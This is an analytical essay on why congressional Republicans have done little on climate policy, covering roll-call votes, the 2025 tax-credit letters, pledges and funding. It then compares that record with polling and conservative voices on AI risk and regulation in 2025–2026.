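Other evidence suggests that the group has adapted to the people in power. In early 2025 Franz said she was "cautiously optimistic" that Trump's cuts to the National Park Service and the Forest Service would benefit both agencies. Preventing wildfires is one of the coalition's causes, but by that summer the Forest Service was short of more than a quarter of its firefighting force, according to a High Country News report summarised by The Daily Climate. Green also found that the group's donors included Amazon, the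 AI company Anthropic, ExxonMobil and the oil company Continental Resources, and that it had come out in favour of data centres within the past year. It does want data centres to invest in clean power.

A group with real leverage could also make politicians regret ignoring it. The American Conservation Coalition's *ACC Co-Hosts 2026 Energy Imperatives Summit* (2026) lists five senior Trump administration officials among the speakers, less than a year after the tax credits were cut. Barnard could reasonably reply that the coalition would have lost its part in the permitting law if it had boycotted them. But officials have little reason to do more about emissions if they expect to be invited regardless.

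## How Republicans in Congress voted, and the pressures on them

In June 2009, three years before Bob Inglis launched republicEn, eight House Republicans voted to cap the country's greenhouse gas emissions. In March 2024, the House voted on a resolution against carbon taxes, and one Republican opposed it. The votes were on different policies, so the fall from eight to one doesn't precisely measure the change in Republican support. But it is hard to find a vote in between that suggests conservative messengers were winning over congressional Republicans on limiting emissions.

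### Five roll calls

The table shows how House Republicans voted on five climate measures. A "no" vote on the two resolutions and the budget law was a vote for climate action.

| Measure | For climate action | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Cap-and-trade bill, June 2009 | 8 | 168 |
| Resolution condemning carbon taxes, July 2018 | 6 | 222 |
| Inflation Reduction Act, August 2022 | 0 | 207 |
| Resolution condemning carbon taxes, March 2024 | 1 | 212 |
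| Budget law cutting clean-energy tax credits, July 2025 | 2 | 218 |

The 2009 bill set emissions targets of 17 percent below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83 percent below by 2050, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. It passed the House 219 to 212, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 477*, and would have failed without the eight Republicans who voted for it. The Senate never voted on it.

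One of the eight was Chris Smith of New Jersey, whose name Benegal and Scruggs later put on the Republican correction in their experiment. Smith and three others, Leonard Lance, Frank LoBiondo and Dave Reichert, were still in the House in July 2018. None of the four voted against that month's resolution, which said that a carbon tax would harm American families and businesses.

The six Republicans who voted against the resolution opposing carbon taxes were Carlos Curbelo, Ileana Ros-Lehtinen and Francis Rooney of Florida, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, Trey Hollingsworth of Indiana and Mia Love of Utah. In 2016 every Republican who voted backed a similar resolution, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *House Votes for Scalise Resolution Opposing Carbon Taxes*. Going from none to six was a real gain, and it came while the Climate Leadership Council was promoting its dividend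 plan.

The gain disappeared without anyone changing sides, because five of the six Republicans left the House. Curbelo and Love lost to Democrats that November, Ros-Lehtinen retired, and Rooney and Hollingsworth later left without losing an election. Fitzpatrick was the only Republican to vote against the 2024 resolution (Dumain, 2024, *Dems join Republicans to pass anti-carbon tax measure*). None of the six lost a primary, so the vote may have been safer than their colleagues thought. The Conservative Climate Caucus was almost three years old by the 2024 vote, but at most one of its members voted against the resolution.

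Both resolutions were nonbinding, so a Republican who privately liked the idea of a carbon tax could vote for them without changing any policy. The vote totals therefore probably understate private support for a tax. But Steve Valk of Citizens' Climate Lobby said in Inside Climate News' *House Votes to Denounce Carbon Taxes* that party leaders, who decide on committee seats, would hold a no vote against a member. Steve Scalise, who sponsored the 2018 resolution, was one of those leaders.

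No Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, the Democrats' 2022 climate law. But the law also contained a new minimum tax on large corporations, more money for tax enforcement and changes to drug pricing (EY, 2022), and a Republican could have voted against it because of any of these.

The 2021 infrastructure law is a useful comparison because it combined money for power lines and electric-car chargers with money for roads and bridges. Nineteen Republican senators and 13 House Republicans voted for it, despite Trump's attacks on it. One of the 13 was David McKinley of West Virginia, who had introduced the 2018 resolution with Scalise. In 2022, redistricting forced him into a primary against another congressman, Alex Mooney. Trump endorsed Mooney, who attacked McKinley's infrastructure vote and won. McKinley's opposition to carbon taxes didn't protect him, which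 suggests that defying Trump was riskier than holding any particular view on climate.

### The letters of 2025

The vote on the 2025 budget law is the most informative of the five, because many Republicans had objected in writing to part of the bill. In March, 21 House Republicans (2025) asked the chairman of the Ways and Means Committee to make only "targeted and pragmatic" changes to the energy tax credits. They warned that repealing some of the credits would raise electricity bills "the very next day". A similar letter in 2024 had 18 signers, according to ESG Dive, so the group was growing.

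It shrank as the vote came closer. In mid-May, 14 members signed a joint statement, published in the Office of Rep. Jen Kiggans' *Kiggans and Colleagues Issue Joint Statement on Clean Energy Tax Credit Reform* (2025). It commended the committee for its "reasonable phase-out schedules" and asked for three changes:

- more time for companies to remove Chinese and other restricted suppliers from their supply chains;
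- eligibility based on when a project starts construction, rather than when it starts producing power;
- a continued right to sell the credits to other companies, which small developers use to raise money.

The House passed its version a week later by 215 votes to 214. The bill was stricter than the draft the 14 had complained about, and it would have failed if one Republican had switched from yes to no. Thirteen of the 14 voted for it. Andrew Garbarino of New York missed the vote because he had fallen asleep, according to the Speaker, who is quoted in The Hill's *House moderates accept sledgehammer approach to green energy tax credits*.

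In June, 13 members wrote to the Senate to ask for much the same changes. In May, pv magazine's *House Republicans warn electricity costs will rise* (2025) had reported another letter from 12 members. Counting both letters, 24 House Republicans signed at least one of the four documents. On July 3 the House approved the final law by 218 to 214, and 23 of the 24 voted for it. Two more Republican "no" votes would have defeated it, because a tied vote fails in the House.

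The exception was Fitzpatrick, who had signed the June letter. But he said he voted no because of the Senate's changes to Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pennsylvania’s Rep. Brian Fitzpatrick is the lone Pa. GOP vote* (2025). The other Republican to vote no, Thomas Massie of Kentucky, objected to the deficit, so neither vote in the table's last row was really a vote for clean energy.

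The Senate passed the law just as narrowly, by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. In April, four Republican senators, Lisa Murkowski, John Curtis, Thom Tillis and Jerry Moran, had signed a letter against repealing the credits outright (Office of Sen. Lisa Murkowski, 2025). Citizens for Responsible Energy Solutions, one of the eco-right groups, publicised the letter. Tillis voted no, mainly over Medicaid. The other three voted yes, though any one of them could have stopped the law by voting no.

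The final law included some changes along the lines the signers had requested in their June letter. The House version had given wind and solar projects 60 days to start construction to qualify for the credits, and the final law gave them a year. Companies also kept the right to sell the credits. The senators who negotiated these changes were probably more responsible for them than the signers were.

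### What the signers wouldn't trade

Most signers who explained their votes cited something else they wanted more. Don Bacon of Nebraska told The New Republic that he had to weigh the whole bill and wanted permanent income tax rates (*The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters’ Wishes on Clean Energy*, 2025). Mike Lawler of New York called the deduction for state and local taxes his "number one focus in Washington".

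Five of the signers (Garbarino, Lawler, Nick LaLota, Young Kim and Tom Kean) had threatened to vote against the bill unless it let people deduct more of their state and local taxes. They got the limit raised from $10,000 to $40,000. They could evidently resist their leaders on this bill, but they didn't make the same threat over energy.

Some opponents of the credits were ready to vote against the bill. *Hard-liners worry about Republicans caving on climate law* (Brugger 2025) reports that 38 House Republicans demanded that the party repeal the whole 2022 law. Four of them, all on the Budget Committee, then blocked the bill in committee on a Friday night. Utility Dive reported that they let it through on Sunday after negotiating deeper cuts to the credits. Those four therefore got more than the 21 members who weren't ready to vote no.

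Party leaders may have known this from the start. In March a reporter asked Buddy Carter of Georgia, one of the 21, how far he would go to defend the credits. "For me, it's not a red line," he said (Brugger 2025, *Green credits not a hill to die on for supportive Republicans*). Once a member says that publicly, his signature gives him little leverage.

Andrew Mills, managing director of the American Conservation Coalition's political arm, told The Hill that the members who gave way were "pragmatic individuals" and that he wasn't too surprised. This forgiving response may have preserved the group's access to senators. But it also showed House members that they could cut the credits without losing the group's good opinion, while groups on the other side were tracking their votes.

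### Bills that Republicans wrote

Four days after the House passed the 2018 resolution, Curbelo introduced a carbon tax bill, with Fitzpatrick as a co-sponsor. The tax would have started at $24 a ton in 2020 and replaced the federal taxes on motor fuel, with most of the revenue going to roads and other infrastructure.

Curbelo's bill offered Republicans an end to the unpopular fuel taxes and a pause on some climate regulation, but the government would have kept most of the carbon tax revenue. A tax of $24 a ton on roughly 5 billion tons of emissions would raise about $120 billion a year, three times what the fuel taxes raised. The conservative complaint that a carbon tax would pay for bigger government was therefore stronger against this bill than against Inglis's swap. The House never voted on the bill.

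The PROVE IT Act was a much smaller proposal and contained no tax. It would require the Energy Department to compare the emissions from making goods in the United States and abroad. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, sponsored it in the Senate with the Democrat Chris Coons, and a committee approved it 14 to 5 in January 2024. Curtis introduced a House version that summer.

Free-market groups fought the bill anyway. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The House passes anti-carbon tax resolution*, Daren Bakst called it "carbon tax legislation". His worry had some basis, because a government has to measure the emissions from imports before it can tax them. Solution aversion seems to have extended here from taxing emissions to measuring them. Parts of the bill still became law later, making it one of the few cases in which Republican legislators have taken a step towards pricing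 carbon, though the step was small and they could deny that it was one.

The Foreign Pollution Fee Act, from Bill Cassidy and Lindsey Graham, would charge importers a fee. The 2023 version never received a vote in either chamber, and Cassidy reintroduced it in 2025. Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group associated with the billionaire brothers Charles and David Koch, has dismissed a border carbon tax as "All Pain, No Gain". Republicans have accepted Trump's much larger tariffs, but he imposed those by executive order, and few Republicans had to vote for them. To pass Cassidy's fee, they would have to cast recorded votes for something opponents call a tax.

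### The endangerment finding

In December 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding required the agency to limit emissions from new vehicles, and it supported later rules for power plants. On February 12, 2026, Trump and Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, announced the repeal of the finding. The agency's main argument was that the Clean Air Act had never given it this power.

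Republican leaders in Congress mostly welcomed the decision. Because the agency acted by regulation, no Republican had to vote on it, so we can't count the dissenters. The House did vote on the same question in 2011, when it passed a bill to stop the EPA from regulating greenhouse gases to address climate change. No Republican voted against it. The Trump administration's 2026 decision did much of what that bill would have done. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Appendix D. Summary of Key Climate Related Votes in Congress* (2019) uses the 2011 vote to classify members' views on climate science.

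Republican voters seem to have been less keen on the repeal, since even among conservatives, more than half still supported regulating carbon dioxide two months later. If voters had felt strongly about regulation, some Republican in a competitive seat would have had a reason to lead a fight over the repeal.

Zeldin's record fits poorly with the idea that Republicans will act on climate change once they accept the science. He doesn't deny the problem, and the American Conservation Coalition supported him, but he removed the government's main legal basis for dealing with it.

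### Pledges, scorecards and primaries

Americans for Prosperity launched its No Climate Tax pledge in July 2008, and Senator Pat Roberts of Kansas signed first, according to ThinkProgress' *What Would Happen If Candidates And Elected Officials Were Asked To Sign*. Signers promise to oppose any climate legislation that brings "a net increase in government revenue". By late 2010 the pledge had more than 530 signers at all levels of government. Of the 85 new Republicans who entered the House after that year's election, 76 had signed as candidates (Grist). By early 2013 the whole House Republican leadership had signed, including Speaker John Boehner (Mother Jones). The Tax Policy Center later counted about 140 House members and 26 senators among the signers.

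The pledge's wording allows some of the eco-right's proposals. Inglis's plan would use a carbon tax to cut payroll taxes, so it wouldn't increase net revenue and a signer could vote for it. It is less clear whether a signer could vote for the dividend plan, because the government would collect the money before paying it out. Curbelo's bill would almost certainly have broken the pledge.

But hardly any signers supported the carbon taxes that the pledge allowed, so its exact terms can't have been what held them back. The pledge probably mattered more as a sign of which groups would object. Americans for Prosperity treated the 2018 resolution, which condemned all carbon taxes, including those the pledge allowed, as a test for its congressional scorecard. Americans for Tax Reform, Grover Norquist's group, issued a similar alert to members in 2024. It also has its own pledge against any tax increase,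 and its *Pledge Signers* (2025) lists Curtis.

A bad score matters most to a member who fears a primary. David Spence, a law professor at the University of Texas, found that 28 of the 38 House Republicans who demanded full repeal of the 2022 law came from districts that leaned Republican by at least 10 points (Inside Climate News, *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*). Those members had far more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat.

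Primary challenges over climate alone seem to be rare. Besides the six Republicans who voted against the 2018 resolution, eight voted for cap-and-trade in 2009. Only one of the eight, Mike Castle of Delaware, lost a primary soon afterwards, and that was for a Senate seat in 2010. Fitzpatrick beat a more conservative challenger by 23 points in 2024, a few weeks after opposing the second resolution.

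The threat is much more serious for Republicans who oppose Trump on a bill he cares about. After Tillis voted against taking up the budget law, Trump said he would look for someone to run against him, and Tillis announced the next day that he wouldn't seek re-election. When Fitzpatrick voted no a few days later, a prominent pro-Trump organiser posted "Message received", and talk of a primary challenge began immediately. Both men had opposed the law mainly over Medicaid. A Republican who wanted to save the tax credits would have had to take the same risk for something his voters cared about less.

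### Money on each side

Published figures suggest that the eco-right's opponents had far more money, but don't show how much more they spent on climate. The Kochs spent $134 million on politics over five years, counting campaign contributions, lobbying and grants to nonprofits, according to Facing South's *NC lawmakers embrace Koch-backed pledge against climate action* (2013). That is about $27 million a year, or 16 times the Climate Leadership Council's revenue in 2018. But the Koch money also paid for work on many other subjects, and the council is only one eco-right group.

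| Who | What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Koch brothers | All political causes, over five years to about 2012 | $134 million |
| Americans for Prosperity | Opposing Barack Obama | $36.7 million |
| Climate Leadership Council | All its revenue, 2018 | $1.7 million |
| American Conservation Coalition and Nature Is Nonpartisan | Defending the tax credits, 2025 | $2.65 million |
| Built for America (business-backed) | Defending the tax credits, 2025 | $1.5 million |

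ClearPath is the main exception to the view that conservative climate groups have little money. Its founder, Jay Faison, sold a stake in his audio-visual equipment company and was reported in 2015 to have put about $165 million into his foundation. That is more than the Kochs' five-year total, although Faison meant it to last for many years. But ClearPath doesn't back a carbon tax, the hardest policy to sell to Republicans, so the best-funded group wasn't testing whether a conservative could persuade them to support one.

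Campaign money doesn't show who influenced whom, either. Of the 76 new House members who had signed the pledge, 57 received contributions from Koch Industries' political action committee. The contributions may have influenced their votes, but the committee would also have looked for candidates who already agreed with it. To distinguish the two, we'd need to know whether members changed their votes after the money started or stopped.

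### Who pays for the eco-right

The eco-right's donors include conservatives such as Faison, companies, and some of the foundations that support mainstream environmental groups. Critics such as the Capital Research Center have cited the foundations' grants to criticize the eco-right.

The Ways and Means chairman, Jason Smith, also made a version of the charge on the House floor in the 2024 debate, when he said that a carbon tax would "appease the president's wealthy environmentalist donors" (Smith (2024), in *Chairman Smith Floor Remarks*). Smith meant Joe Biden's donors, but a Republican who had taken money from the same foundations would have had trouble distancing himself.

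It is harder to show that the charge changed any votes. None of the members who explained themselves in 2025 mentioned who was paying for the campaign to save the credits. Opponents had a simpler way to link the credits to Democrats, which was to name them after the Green New Deal. This out-group cue works even on people who have never heard of the MacArthur Foundation. In the American Energy Alliance's *AEA Joins With 31 Organizations Urging Congress to Repeal Green New Deal* (2025), 32 groups called the credits "green new deal subsidies", although some were older than the plan.

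### Local jobs

Local jobs should have given Republicans a reason to support clean energy. About 85 percent of the private investment encouraged by the 2022 law went to Republican districts, according to an estimate by the clean-energy business group E2, cited by Air Freight News. The jobs tested whether Republicans would defend clean energy out of economic self-interest, without being persuaded about climate change.

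Jobs from projects funded under the law had some influence on what members said. Only 10 of the 38 members who wanted full repeal had such projects in their districts. But safe rural districts may attract fewer factories, and safe seats also make repeal easier to support. The jobs had almost no influence on the final vote. Carter had seven projects and 4,462 jobs in his district, but he voted for the bill in May and again in July.

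A House district has around 350,000 workers, so those jobs came to a little over 1 percent of the total. Companies had promised some of the jobs but not yet created them, so those jobs had no workers who could complain about losing them. Carter had another reason to stay close to Trump, since he had just begun a Senate campaign and needed Republican primary voters across Georgia.

### Five explanations

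The votes can help us choose between five explanations for why Republicans moved so little. The table includes the 2026 permitting law, which nearly all House Republicans supported.

| Explanation | What we'd expect to see | Votes that fit | Votes that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak messengers | Members vote for a climate policy once someone has convinced them it is good | Few votes test this directly | The 2025 law, which 23 of 24 defenders of the credits supported |
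| Too little reach | Members vote differently where more voters are worried | The 2018 resolution, where three of the six dissenters came from Florida | The 2025 law, which members from worried districts supported |
| Stronger opposing cues | Members follow their leaders, whatever the policy | The 2024 resolution, the 2025 law and the permitting law | The 2021 infrastructure law, which 13 members backed against their leaders |
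| Dislike of the policy | Members reject taxes and limits but accept other measures | Both resolutions and the permitting law | The 2025 law, for members who liked the credits |
| Low issue salience | Members give up climate policy to get something else | The 2025 law | Both resolutions, which offered nothing in exchange |

Weak messengers can't explain much of what happened in 2025. The signers had already said that the credits created jobs and kept bills down, so a more persuasive speaker would have had nothing left to persuade them of. This holds whether a conservative group, a solar company or their own reading had convinced them. Weak messengers could still explain the lack of support for carbon taxes, which few Republicans in Congress have ever said they like. But even with their prestige, Baker and Shultz didn't get their plan introduced as a bill.

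It is harder to judge whether reaching more voters would have changed how members voted. Yale estimates cited by The New Republic show that 68 percent of voters in Kean's New Jersey district and 60 percent in Kiggans's Virginia district are worried about global warming. Both members voted for the 2025 law, so raising concern to those levels in other districts wouldn't necessarily have changed their members' votes. However, these figures include Democrats, and Republican members worry first about their primary voters. There is probably no district where most Republican primary voters rank climate highly, so nobody knows how a member from such a district would vote.

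It is hard to tell whether Republicans in Congress vote against climate policies because their leaders oppose them or because they dislike the policies themselves, since leaders have almost always opposed the policies that Republicans dislike. Trump can't be the whole explanation, because 95 percent of House Republicans who voted in 2009 opposed cap-and-trade, even though McCain had run for president on a cap-and-trade plan the year before. But that vote doesn't separate the two causes, because House leaders opposed the bill and so did many voters who disliked higher energy prices. Permitting doesn't separate them either, because Trump wanted it and the party already liked it. If Trump endorsed Cassidy's import fee, a vote on it would be a much better test.

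Dislike of the policy doesn't explain why 23 of the signers voted to cut the tax credits, because they liked the credits. Trump and the leadership pressed them to vote yes, but five of them resisted the same pressure over the state and local tax deduction. They expected their voters to notice a bigger deduction but not the loss of a solar credit. So they gave in to the pressure to cut the credits because the credits had low salience with voters.

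The same combination can explain the votes on the two resolutions, where there was nothing to trade. A Republican who voted against them could expect almost no reward from his voters and at least some trouble from the leadership, Americans for Prosperity and Norquist. With so little to gain, even minor trouble would be enough to decide his vote.

Low salience and opposing pressure together therefore fit more of the votes than any single explanation does. When the proposal is a tax, dislike of the policy adds to the problem. Reach still matters, because a conservative speaker who made enough Republican voters care about climate could give members a reason to resist the pressure. But he would have to do more than persuade those voters that warming is real. They would have to care about it as much as New York's suburban homeowners care about their property taxes.

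## Republicans and conservative voices on AI risk

Republicans are much closer to Democrats on AI than on climate change. In national polls from October 2026, 54 to 61 percent of Republicans wanted more government regulation of AI, although their president was resisting it. But the parties have been moving apart on AI since 2023. Most conservatives who warn about AI talk about children, jobs and the power of technology companies, concerns that overlap only partly with AI risk.

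### How Republican concern has changed

Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the results by party, counting independents with the party they lean towards:

| More concerned than excited (%) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
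|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| Republicans minus Democrats | +14 | +14 | +13 | +9 | −1 | −7 |

The latest survey, reported in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), covered 3,488 adults in June 2026. If they were split about evenly between the parties, the margin of error on the difference between the parties would be roughly 3.5 points, or somewhat more after weighting. So the Democrats' 7-point lead is probably real, and it reverses an earlier Republican lead.

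Republican concern about AI fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025 and then stopped falling. Nearly all the change in the past year came from Democrats. The share of Republicans who are more excited than concerned has barely changed since 2023, going from 9 to 10 percent, while the share who feel both equally has risen from 31 to 40 percent.

Concern rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but hardly changed among moderates in both parties. Zaller's model would predict something like this if party leaders had begun to disagree.

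But the Republican decline had begun by 2024, before Trump returned to office, so his cues as president can't explain all of it. As technology executives became friendlier to Trump, some conservatives may have worried less about AI and some liberals more.

Republicans' views on AI and jobs have barely changed. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years was 70 percent in 2024 and 68 percent in 2026. Among Democrats, that share rose from 58 to 75 percent.

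### Regulation, speed and control

Support for regulation has held up better than concern. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, found that 61 percent of Republicans favoured more regulation. *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*, by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reported the same figure from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 3,526 registered voters.

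Two other national polls asked about the speed of AI development and the worst outcomes. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) covers an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults. The table also includes a June poll, reported by the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

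| Answer (%) | When in 2026 | Republicans | Democrats | Poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a formal government review of AI models | June | 64 | 76 | Fort Worth Star-Telegram |
| AI is developing too fast | September | 54 | 76 | Labow |
| Supports stricter regulation | October | 61 | 80 | CNA |
| Wants more regulation | October | 61 | 74 | Navigator Research |
| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | October | 54 | 80 | The Pulse of NH |
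| High risk that AI leads to human extinction | October | 24 | 40 | The Pulse of NH |

A majority of Republicans take the more cautious position in every row but the last. The parties differ by 12 to 26 points, a wide gap given that they barely differed a year earlier. The gap is still far narrower than on climate change, where they are more than 50 points apart on whether humans are the main cause of warming.

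The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) found a similar pattern in Georgia, where 61 percent of Republican and 82 percent of Democratic likely voters thought the government should do more to regulate AI rather than leave it to the companies.

In December 2025, Navigator Research found that 59 percent of Republicans and 63 percent of Democrats favoured AI regulation. Ten months later, support had risen by 2 points among Republicans and 11 among Democrats, widening the gap from 4 points to 13. If each survey included about 400 Democrats, the margin of error on their rise would be about 6 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The parties are therefore diverging on regulation too, but Republicans have not turned against it so far.

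Some polls find only a weak party divide on AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 interviews in mid-September, found that views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship" and depended more on whether people expected it to take jobs. In the spring, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 22 percent in each party thought she would have done about the same, far more agreement than on the other issues. People who see no difference between the parties on AI don't yet have a party position to follow.

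Labow also reports that similar shares of Republicans and Democrats think keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. About eight in ten adults agree. This question is the closest to AI risk and shows the least division, but respondents give up nothing by agreeing, since almost nobody wants AI out of human control.

Republicans disagree more when the question mentions something they might have to give up. They are more likely than Democrats to want the government to prioritise economic growth and competition with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*). Yet six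 in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently of other countries on AI rules, while six in ten Democrats wanted coordination (Fox News, 2026). The Republican preference is a problem for anyone who thinks only an agreement with China can make a slowdown safe.

About a quarter of Republicans see a high risk that AI will cause human extinction, which gives a rough idea of how many hold the most severe fear. Majorities in both parties see a high risk that AI will hack secure computer systems or eliminate many jobs. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62 percent of all voters said AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, almost twice the share of adults in the ABC poll who saw a high risk of extinction. People can believe AI could threaten humanity without thinking it likely.

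### How much AI matters to voters

It is less clear how high a priority AI is for voters. Navigator found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though it still comes behind inflation and the economy. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) similarly summarized the polling just before the election as showing that voters were wary of AI but didn't rank it high among the issues that decided their votes.

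An exit poll seems to contradict this, with 56 percent of voters calling AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But people asked about one subject by itself can call it important without ranking it against anything else, which was also a problem with climate polls.

The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which affect people's electricity bills and neighbourhoods. In the ABC poll, 58 percent of Republicans opposed a new data centre in their own community. Georgians who opposed building more data centres gave the environment, local quality of life, and water and electricity use as their main reasons. A Republican can vote against a data centre for these reasons without thinking about loss of control of AI.

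### Who is speaking, and about what

Conservatives who warn about AI hold a wider range of roles in the party than the eco-right's messengers did. They include sitting senators and governors, and some of the broadcasters most popular with Trump's supporters.

| Speaker | Standing | Main worries | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley | Senator, Missouri | Children, jobs, company power, loss of control | No companion chatbots for minors; federal testing of the most advanced systems |
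| Marsha Blackburn | Senator, Tennessee | Children; copies of musicians' voices | Federal protections before any limit on state laws |
| Ron DeSantis, Spencer Cox, Sarah Huckabee Sanders | Governors of Florida, Utah and Arkansas | Children, consumers, states' authority | Freedom for states to write their own rules |
| Steve Bannon | Former Trump strategist and podcast host | Company power, jobs, superintelligence | Federal action; a halt to superintelligence |
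| Glenn Beck | Broadcaster | Superintelligence, human freedom | The same halt |
| Johnnie Moore, Samuel Rodriguez | Evangelical leaders with ties to Trump | Machines that nobody can control | Useful AI tools, but no uncontrollable superhuman systems |
| Institute for Family Studies | Think tank on marriage and family | Children, AI companions, family life | State and federal safeguards |
| American Principles Project | Socially conservative campaign group | Children, technology companies | State and federal safeguards |
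| Alliance for Secure AI | Nonprofit led by a Republican strategist | Advanced AI beyond human control, jobs | Safeguards on advanced AI; public education |

Hawley is the most important of them for AI risk because he has a vote and has written a bill that covers loss of control. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require the most advanced systems to go through an Energy Department testing programme before release, with tests for dangers including loss of control. A month later the two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors. Hawley's complaints that a few companies are gathering too much power also count as worries about AI risk.

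Blackburn's worries are narrower. She has worked for years on children's online safety and on protecting performers from imitation, which matters a great deal in Nashville. Singers have good reason to fear AI copies of their voices, but preventing those copies would do almost nothing about a system that escapes its developer's control. The governors' laws and proposals are similarly narrow, mostly covering chatbots, children and consumer protection.

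The broadcasters went furthest by supporting a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published a statement calling for the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. Bannon signed it, as did Beck, who had once attacked Bob Inglis on Fox News.

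Their signatures are hard to explain as a favour to the left, and a scientist would struggle to reach their audiences. But Prince Harry and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. A conservative who hears about Rice first may take her signature as a sign that the statement is a cause of the left.

The evangelical leaders Moore and Rodriguez made a similar distinction in an open letter to Trump in May 2025. They supported rapid work on AI that could cure diseases, but not on autonomous, smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. This let them ask Trump for restraint without opposing American leadership in AI. Pope Leo XIV has also warned Silicon Valley about AI, but he speaks to Catholics of every party, so people wouldn't take his views as a Republican cue.

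Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, once managed a Senate campaign for John Cornyn of Texas. He resembles the people who run the eco-right groups in being a party professional with good contacts but no large following. The Institute for Family Studies and the American Principles Project earned their standing among social conservatives on subjects unrelated to AI.

None of these speakers leads the party in Congress or can speak for the White House. Hawley and Bannon may make it respectable for a Republican to worry about AI, but they can't say on the party's behalf that it shares the worry. The speakers also ask for different policies. A state law on chatbots for teenagers and a national halt to superintelligence need different coalitions, and a senator can vote for the chatbot law and consider the matter settled.

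### The 99–1 vote

These conservatives had their biggest success in the summer of 2025, on the same budget law that cut the clean-energy tax credits. The House version included a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause to tie it to federal broadband money.

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders, asked congressional leaders to drop the proposed ban on state AI laws. Steve Bannon and the family groups also campaigned against it. Marsha Blackburn first negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on children and performers. She then decided the exemptions were too weak and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in an amendment to remove the ban. On July 1, 2025, the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep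 the ban.

Fewer senators opposed the ban than the tally suggests. Once it was clear that the ban would fail, its supporters had no reason to go on record for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn's change of mind probably mattered more than the last 40 or so votes.

Resisting was much easier on AI than on the energy credits in the same law. Senators could remove the AI clause by amendment and still vote for the tax cuts, and removing it added almost nothing to the deficit. Trump's advisers wanted the clause, but he hadn't made it a test of loyalty. Blackburn also had an industry in her home state that cared about the outcome, which few defenders of a solar credit had.

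The vote shows that conservative speakers can help defeat a measure that technology companies want. It is much weaker evidence of Republican support for action on loss of control, because the arguments that united them were about children, artists and states' rights. Senators also voted to protect the states' freedom to regulate, rather than for a regulation. CNA reported that by October 2026 Congress had still not agreed on any law setting guardrails for AI.

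The victory also didn't stop President Trump from signing an executive order in December 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Cues from Trump

Trump has said fairly consistently that limits on AI would let China win. In September 2026, as Axios reported, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and on September 29 he promised never to "stifle" the technology. He has also called warnings about AI a "hoax", the word he uses for climate change.

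That same day he announced a voluntary accord with Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The companies agreed to safety principles that include working with independent auditors, but the accord states no consequences for a company that doesn't comply. Trump had taken a similar approach in June, with an order asking developers to voluntarily submit their models for government review.

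The accord could signal to worried Republicans that the president has dealt with the problem, which would make asking for a law look like distrust of him. But a conservative speaker could also use the accord to argue that even Trump's White House saw something to check, since auditors would be pointless if the danger were a hoax.

So far Republicans seem able to support both Trump and more regulation. In the ABC poll, 80 percent of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, as did 49 percent of other Republicans. MAGA supporters make up about six in ten Republicans, so overall approval was about

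0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 49 ≈ 68 percent

Since 54 percent of Republicans also said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, at least 22 percent (68 + 54 − 100) must hold both views. Their support for regulation seems most likely to weaken if Trump attacks a particular bill. Many Republicans who favoured the Paris climate agreement didn't object when he withdrew the United States from it.

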